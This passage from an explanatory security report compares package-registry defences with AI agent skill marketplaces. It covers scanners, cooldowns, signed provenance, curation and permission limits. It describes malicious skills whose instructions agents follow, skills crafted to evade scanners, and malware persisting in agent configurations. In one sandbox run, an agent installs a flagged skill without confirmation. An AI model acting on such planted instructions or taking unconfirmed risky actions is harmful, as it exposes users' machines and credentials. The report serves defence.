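Many of the attacks were also easy to detect. Guo and colleagues found that 80.3% of the malicious versions did not disguise their code, and they attribute this to the lack of mandatory scanning before publication. npm now scans packages before publishing them, which gives attackers more reason to hide malicious code, so detectors may do worse than these figures suggest. Trained classifiers had already become less effective over time. One classifier's score fell from 87% to 39% between 2021 and 2023 as malware became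 simpler and looked more like ordinary code.

Newer models still have trouble with large files. Noirot Ferrand and colleagues, most of whom work at Socket, collected 4,884 package files from 2025 and 2026 and studied the 512 longest. Scanners could read only 69% to 86% of these, because the rest exceeded the amount of text the model accepts. The team's tool, CASHEWS, first shortens a file. It decodes hidden passages, separates bundled components, removes code that seems irrelevant and abbreviates long strings. If the file is still too long, the scanner reads its three most suspicious parts. These are the results when the model got one simple prompt per file or part:

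| Model | Malicious files missed | Harmless files flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 36.7% → 21.1% | 1.2% → 2.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 34.9% → 19.3% | 0% → 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 34.3% → 15.7% | 0% → 0.9% |

SocketAI's three-stage method, run with the same models, cost three to eight times as much as the single prompt. It missed fewer attacks than the single prompt on the original files with two of the models, but more with DeepSeek. The team concludes that better models have made the extra stages mostly unnecessary.

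CASHEWS lowers costs by about a third on large files that a scanner could already read. But the total cost for all 512 files nearly doubled for GPT-5.6 Luna, from $6.26 to $12.07, because the scanner also read files it had previously skipped.

GPT-5.6 Luna raised no false alarms, but it was tested on only 346 harmless files, so its true false-positive rate could be almost 0.9%. At that rate, it would raise over 200 false alarms a day if npm's 30,000 daily packages were like these files. MalGuard's test on PyPI gives a better idea of what happens with real uploads. It flagged 144 of the 64,348 packages, 113 of them correctly, a precision of 78%. The false alarms were 25 test demos and six pranks, such as a package that displays "Crazy Thursday" messages.

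MalGuard's false-positive rate was about 0.05%, five times the rate that PyPI's administrators had called unacceptable. It produced only about 26 alerts a week, though, which at a minute each would take slightly more than the 20 minutes the administrators were willing to spend. PyPI had removed 109 of the 113 malicious packages when the team wrote its paper. The test doesn't show how many malicious packages MalGuard missed.

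### Waiting before installing

Most attacks on popular packages are discovered quickly, so developers can avoid many of them by waiting before they install a new version. PyPI recommends a waiting period, or cooldown, such as three days, and Python's installers can enforce one. In July 2026, GitHub made three days the default for Dependabot, its service that proposes updates to a project's packages. Zorz (2026) reports in *GitHub's npm package firewall can block brand-new versions before they install* that companies can now enforce a similar rule for their developers.

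Past attacks show where a three-day wait would help:

| Attack | Time until exposure | Would three days be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| litellm, 2026 | 2 h 32 min until quarantine | Yes |
| telnyx, 2026 | 3 h 42 min until quarantine | Yes |
| ChainDrop, 2026 | About a day until public analyses | Yes |
| event-stream, 2018 | Nearly two months | No |
| Long-running npm campaign, 2023–2026 | Up to three years | No |

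Waiting to install a new version helps only if someone else examines it in the meantime. Users who had installed litellm reported the malicious release, and if everyone waited three days, fewer people would be in a position to do that. But companies that scan the registry would still check the new version on the first day. Urgent fixes don't have to wait, because Dependabot lets security updates through immediately.

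### What trusted publishing and signatures prevent

A developer used to need a long-lived token, which works like a password, to publish packages automatically. Anyone who stole the token could publish too, as happened with litellm and telnyx. With trusted publishing, the registry accepts releases from a particular automated build process, which receives a token that soon expires, so a thief who finds it later can't use it. By the end of 2025, more than 50,000 PyPI projects used trusted publishing, and it accounted for over 20% of uploaded files. Both litellm and telnyx adopted it after the attacks.

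A release can also carry signed provenance, a statement of which repository and build process produced it. If a package's releases have always had signed provenance and a new one doesn't, users have reason to suspect a stolen token. GitHub says people already watch for packages that stop using trusted publishing.

ChainDrop got past both measures. Its attackers took over a maintainer's GitHub account, put their code into the real repository and started the normal release process. According to Aikido, cited in *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026), the malicious versions went out with valid provenance. The signature correctly identified where the malicious package came from.

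Other recent changes block different steps of such attacks. According to GitHub, npm has offered staged publishing since May 2026, an option that holds a new version until a maintainer approves it with a second login factor. This would probably have stopped ChainDrop's first release unless the attackers also had that factor. PyPI now refuses new files for releases more than 14 days old, so that an attacker with stolen credentials can't add a malicious file to a version people already trust (LinuxBot's *PyPI now rejects new files after 14 days*).

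The change with the widest effect may be that npm version 12 turns off install scripts unless the user approves them. In Guo and colleagues' collection, 81.6% of malicious versions declared an install script, but only 2.2% of all npm packages do. ChainDrop also started through an install script. Attackers can still hide code in a package, but it would run only when a program uses the package.

InfoQ's *GitHub Hardens npm and Actions Defaults, Drawing Debate over Delays versus Signing* (2026) notes that many of GitHub's changes alter default behavior. Developers who never look at their settings therefore benefit too.

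### What carries over to agent hubs

Registries and agent hubs remove reported malware at similar speeds, but hubs are slower to notice it. The Paperclip skills were removed within 12 hours of a report, which would be normal on PyPI, but that report took three weeks to arrive. The same attacker's PyPI packages stayed up for less than two hours. Hubs are only starting to attract companies that scan every upload, which registries have had years to do.

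Code scanners carry over most directly to skills. Rules that follow data from a private file to an outside address can catch credential theft by either a package or a skill's script. In Guo and colleagues' test, tools caught an average of 85% of packages that both collected data and sent it out, but only 40% of those that just collected it. npm now also scans MCP servers published there, like postmark-mcp, but its scan can't cover tool descriptions that change later.

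Harmless skills are harder to recognize than harmless packages. Many useful skills log in to services and send data to them, while few packages need an install script or read a user's keys. Even in packages, credential theft was among the hardest attacks to detect, because libraries that handle logins use the same operations. This may be why skill-vetter with Qwen3.6 blocked about 1 in 16 harmless skills while MalGuard flagged about 1 in 2,000 harmless packages, though the two tests used very different samples.

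The written instructions in a skill have no real counterpart in most packages. A package may have a README file, but the computer doesn't act on it. In Guo and colleagues' test, Vu and colleagues' OSS Detect Backdoor raised many of its false alarms by matching command names in such files. A package scanner can avoid these false alarms by ignoring the documentation, but a skill scanner can't, because the agent follows it. Comparing a submission with past attacks, as IntelGuard does, could still help with instructions, but an attacker can reword a sentence more easily than a working program.

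A publisher's history can help identify malicious packages and skills, since a new account that uploads hundreds of either is suspicious. But a good history can mislead in both cases. ChainDrop, event-stream and the hijacked browser extensions all reached users through projects with long, honest records.

Signed provenance would help hubs identify copied skills. It would have shown that the Paperclip skills came from a clone rather than the real project's repository, and it would have kept Gen Agent Trust Hub from crediting Anthropic with a skill that another account had published. Waiting periods can also be applied to skills and to MCP servers installed as packages, but not to remote servers.

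Attacks can also spread from package registries to agents. ChainDrop added itself to the configuration files of Claude Code and GitHub Copilot on infected machines to keep running. A user could therefore have a compromised agent without installing any extension from a hub.

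## What should marketplaces and users do with a verdict?

A marketplace can act on a scanner's verdict in several ways, and its choice determines what happens when the scanner is wrong. On a hub of 100,000 skills, 1 in 300 of them malicious, a scanner with the error rates of skill-vetter using Qwen3.6 would flag about 310 malicious skills and 6,280 harmless ones, and pass 23 malicious skills.

| What the hub does with a flagged skill | Effect on the 310 malicious skills | Effect on the 6,280 harmless skills |
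|---|---|---|
| Blocks it | Nobody can install them | Their authors lose all new users until they win an appeal |
| Hides it from search | Only people with a direct link find them | Their authors gain few new users |
| Shows a warning | They harm only users who ignore the warning | Users see 20 false warnings for every true one |
| Holds it until a person has read it | Nobody can install them in the meantime | Their authors wait, and the hub pays for the reading |
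| Ranks it lower | Fewer people come across them | Fewer people come across them |

The 23 missed skills stay available in every case. Warnings may even make them look safer, because users could take the absence of a warning as approval.

At ten minutes per skill, reading everything the scanner flagged would take about 1,100 hours. In *Skills are the new npm install, so we scanned ours*, Alfred and Bob (2026) describe the same work at a small company. They ran SkillSpector's rules, without a model, on 107 skills, plugins and sets of configuration files. It raised 276 findings rated HIGH or CRITICAL, and they read them all. None was malicious, and 269 were plain false alarms, such as a skill that quotes an attack phrase to tell the agent to ignore it. They now get alerts only about findings that nobody has read yet, so the first reading takes the most time. The rules also blocked nine of ten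 malicious skills that Alfred and Bob had planted as a test.

With so many false alarms, a hub can hardly block everything it flags. It can block the few skills that show clear evidence of an attack, send the next most serious cases for human review, and use the remaining findings to label and rank skills.

### What the marketplaces do

ClawHub comes close to this arrangement. It can block downloads of unsafe releases, hide or remove listings, and ban publishers, according to OpenClaw's *Acceptable Usage*. A severe finding can also put a publisher on hold, which hides anything they publish next until someone reviews the case, as OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* explains. Skills marked "Review" or "Warn" come with advice to the user. In ClawHub's June data, ClawScan labeled 124 skills suspicious for each one it labeled malicious, so most of its adverse verdicts leave the decision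 to the user.

OpenClaw shows a separate risk level, which estimates how much power a skill has when someone uses it as intended. A skill that publishes posts might get "Review" with medium risk because it acts through the user's account, even though its behavior fits its purpose.

On skills.sh, the same label can apply to a skill that is powerful and one that is malicious. The site, owned by the cloud company Vercel, publishes results from three outside scanners and has a security leaderboard to show developers the state of the skills they install (Snyk). One scanner, Socket, gave a "Warn" to deepsec, a skill from Vercel's own account. Socket found that deepsec passes on credentials and reads untrusted text, but that it fits its stated purpose and isn't clearly malicious (skills.sh, 2026). Snyk gave a skill named vercel a "Fail" for insecure handling of credentials, though the credentials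 quoted in its audit look like test values, such as "secret_abc123" (skills.sh, 2026). A user who sees only "Fail" can't tell whether a skill steals credentials or just has careless documentation.

Anthropic scans every version of a plugin submitted to its directory, and a version can pass, fail or wait for a reviewer. By default, even a version that passes isn't public until a reviewer publishes it. If a new version fails, users keep getting the last published one. If it fails the security scan, later versions also wait until a reviewer clears the plugin. The directory accepts at most ten submissions a day from one organization. Under that limit, the ClawHub user who uploaded 354 malicious skills in one day would have needed 36 days, even if the scanner had missed all of them.

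Anthropic lists a new MCP server, which it calls a connector, as "Community" after an automatic check for policy compliance. Reviewers later test the tools of some connectors and mark those connectors "Verified". An automatic process chooses which connectors they test, favoring those that seem most useful to users, so the lack of a "Verified" label is weak evidence of danger. Anthropic says that verification isn't a security audit and that the developer can change the tools afterward.

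OpenAI requires developers to resolve automated findings before review. After publication, developers must upload changed skills again, but OpenAI detects changes to a plugin's MCP server automatically and publishes eligible ones once they pass automated checks (OpenAI). These checks can cover the tool definitions that a server returns, but not what its operator does with the data. OpenAI also verifies every publisher's identity, which makes it harder for a banned one to return under a new name.

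### Appeals and misses

An honest author needs to know why a scanner rejected an extension, but an attacker can use the same explanation to fix what the scanner noticed. When a version of a skill on ClawHub is marked malicious, its owner can download the full scan results, correct the skill and upload it under a new version number. After a failed security scan, Anthropic's directory may show the author only a category, such as "Sends data to an undisclosed destination". Google withholds the details when it removes a browser extension as malware.

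Marketplace staff hear most appeals. ClawHub has an appeal form for banned accounts, and an earlier version of its rules also let owners request a new scan of a flagged skill (OpenClaw). Model reviewers' verdicts can vary between runs, so rescanning unchanged files gives a malicious skill another chance to pass. Anthropic's directory allows one written appeal per decision, and an author who edits or resubmits a rejected plugin loses the right to appeal that decision. OpenAI handles appeals by email. When a developer, _millie.on, asked on its forum where to find the reason for a rejection (*App rejected after a month with no explanation*), the reply was to answer the rejection email with the case number and any new information.

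Anthropic's *Get started with skill and plugin scanning* describes how its Enterprise plan scans the skills and plugins that employees upload. Each scan returns pass, warn or fail. After a warning, the user must acknowledge a banner. A failure blocks the extension unless a company administrator selects "Allow anyway", which allows only that version. Anthropic also stores results, so uploading the same files again returns the same verdict, though changing a single line could produce a different one.

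When a malicious extension gets through, the marketplace usually removes it after an outsider reports it. Unit 42 found five malicious skills on ClawHub between February and May 2026, after ClawHub had begun scanning. OpenClaw deleted the skills and banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them. Neither OpenClaw nor Anthropic guarantees the safety of extensions that pass their checks.

The terms of Anthropic's directories place legal responsibility on developers, who agree to cover any claims against Anthropic that arise from their software. Anthropic may test the software but is "not obligated to monitor" it (Anthropic). This arrangement may work when the developer is a careless company with assets and a reputation, but an anonymous thief is unlikely to pay anyone. Because the terms bind developers, they don't by themselves settle what users can claim from Anthropic, but the loss falls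 first on whoever installed the extension.

### A warning that nothing acted on

When Hossain and colleagues ran a skill named update in a sandbox, it tried to install an unrelated trading program. VirusTotal and ClawHub's own scanner had already marked the skill suspicious. Its instructions pointed to unverified text on a public paste site and to a program from an arbitrary GitHub account, and two antivirus engines had classified it as a trojan.

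The team installed the skill anyway, as the experiment required. The agent went ahead without asking for confirmation, because nothing passed the scanners' warnings on to the software that ran the skill. It made at least 22 tool calls in five sessions over about half an hour. It had got as far as verifying the downloaded program when the installation failed because the agent lacked administrator rights, and it kept working for seven more minutes. Hossain and colleagues conclude that the installation would have succeeded on a machine that grants those rights without a password, as many automated build systems do.

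This was one run, and the testers ignored the warnings on purpose, so it gives no evidence about how often users ignore them. It does show that a label on a web page has no effect on an agent that never receives it. Some agents can also install skills themselves, so a person may never see the page.

Software can enforce a verdict when someone downloads or installs an extension, or each time the agent loads it. JFrog runs private package registries, and its documentation, *Scanning AI Agent Skills*, describes policies that block downloads of malicious skills and notify a security team about suspicious ones. Alfred and Bob's company requires everything to pass its scanner before entering the skills folder. Checking at each load also catches verdicts that change after installation. ClawHub publishes a record of each skill's publisher, source, abilities and scan result, which users can retrieve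 with a terminal command (OpenClaw). An agent could run the same command before loading a skill and stop if the verdict had worsened.

### Install only from a curated collection

In June 2026, Trail of Bits argued that no amount of scanning can reliably detect malicious skills and that organizations should install only from collections selected by people they trust. Its own malicious test skills had passed the scanners of ClawHub, Cisco and skills.sh, but its argument relies more on the general limits of scanning than on those particular scanners. An attacker can keep adjusting a skill until it passes, while the scanner stays the same. A skill can also mix code, data and prose in any way, so there is a lot to check, and the cost of running models pushes hubs toward weaker models that read shortened files.

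A curator inside the company also has information that a hub lacks. If a skill changes where the user's machine gets its software, the curator can find out whether the new address belongs to the company. The curator can also refuse a skill because nobody needs it, without deciding whether it is malicious.

Curation handles updates well if the collection pins each version and someone reads the next one before releasing it. Organizations can also enforce curation. In Claude Code, a company can keep a private marketplace that an administrator can require on every machine (Anthropic), and the administrator can use another setting to limit which marketplaces employees can install from.

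The main drawback of human review is the time it takes. At ten minutes each, the 85,130 ClawHub skills that Yang and colleagues collected would take seven people a year to review, and the four million files on SkillsMP would take more than 300 people a year. The makers of the note-taking app Obsidian tried human review of community plugins but couldn't keep up with submissions, so later versions of approved plugins went unreviewed. They have since automated the review of submissions, though people still read some of the plugins. An organization that uses fifty skills has far fewer to review, but it still needs someone able to review them.

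Small companies often have no such person. Novaknown's *Anthropic Sold Small Teams Claude Add-ons and Kept the Malware Check* (2026) criticizes Anthropic for offering its scan only on the Enterprise plan, which requires at least 20 seats, while telling other customers to audit skills thoroughly. On the cheaper Team plan, administrators can see the names of skills that employees create but not the files, so they can't audit them.

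Curation is also the least open of the options. An unknown author's useful skill reaches nobody until a curator takes an interest in it. Curators also make mistakes, since even expert teams have disagreed about which skills are malicious. Trail of Bits isn't neutral, because it maintains one of the collections it recommends, but its structural arguments don't depend on its neutrality.

### Screen everything

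Companies that make scanners make a good argument that screening is worthwhile because most attackers put little effort into each skill. One actor used a single template to produce more than half of the malicious skills that Liu and colleagues confirmed. A scanner can remove such skills from an open hub before anyone installs them, without shutting out unknown authors. The cheapest reviewers have model fees low enough for a hub to repeat the scan for every new version.

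Snyk's *Why Your "Skill Scanner" Is Just False Security (and Maybe Malware)* (2026) argues for language models over keyword rules, which treat command-line access the same way in a deployment tool, where it is normal, and a recipe finder, where it is alarming. Snyk found that one community scanner on ClawHub, SkillGuard, was malware. Another, Skill Defender, passed a test skill that secretly sent out the name of the user's computer, and reported 20 dangerous findings in its own files. Snyk sells a model-based scanner and chose the competitors it tested, but models also did better than rules in larger independent tests.

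Trail of Bits and the scanner makers are partly talking about different attackers. Skill-vetter caught nearly all malicious skills in ordinary benchmarks but few that researchers had altered to evade scanners. A hub that screens its uploads can therefore expect to remove crude attacks and miss many careful ones. Unit 42's five skills got through, but nobody has counted how many others did.

Scanning and human review are compatible. Curators can scan a skill before reading it, and Anthropic's *Skills for enterprise* advises companies to turn on scanning to complement a review checklist.

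### Limit what an extension can do

Limiting what an extension can do works even if nobody has recognized the extension as malicious. Two scanners correctly warned about the update skill, but it was a lack of administrator rights that prevented the installation.

Hossain and colleagues also found that most confirmed attack events in their logs involved five tools, which run commands, write files, install skills or start other agents. Tools that only read information produced almost none, although the agent used them often. Requiring the agent to ask permission before using the five tools could therefore prevent much of the harm. The evidence is thin because most runs used GPT-3.5-turbo and covered only a few skills. Of about 45,000 events, 96% were supply-chain problems or privilege abuse, many of them repeated attempts, and only 11 involved data exposure. The logs therefore provide little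 evidence about hidden data theft, which can succeed with one file read and one ordinary web request.

Limits on what skills can do cost nothing per skill, leave a hub open to everyone, and still apply after an update. But someone has to set them, and they interfere with honest extensions that need wide access. Claude Code has a setting that stops skills from running shell commands, according to Novaknown, and it would break many useful skills along with the malicious ones.

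Restricting where an agent may send data protects against theft better than a scanner's verdict does. If the agent can contact only addresses that its user has approved, the CSV skill's upload fails whatever the verdict. The phone-call skill clawcall would need approval for one address, which its user can easily recognize as the service they chose.

Even that rule wouldn't have stopped postmark-mcp, because it sent its hidden copies through the same email service as the real messages. The user had approved the service, and the tool needed it to work. Preventing that theft would have required reviewing the update itself.
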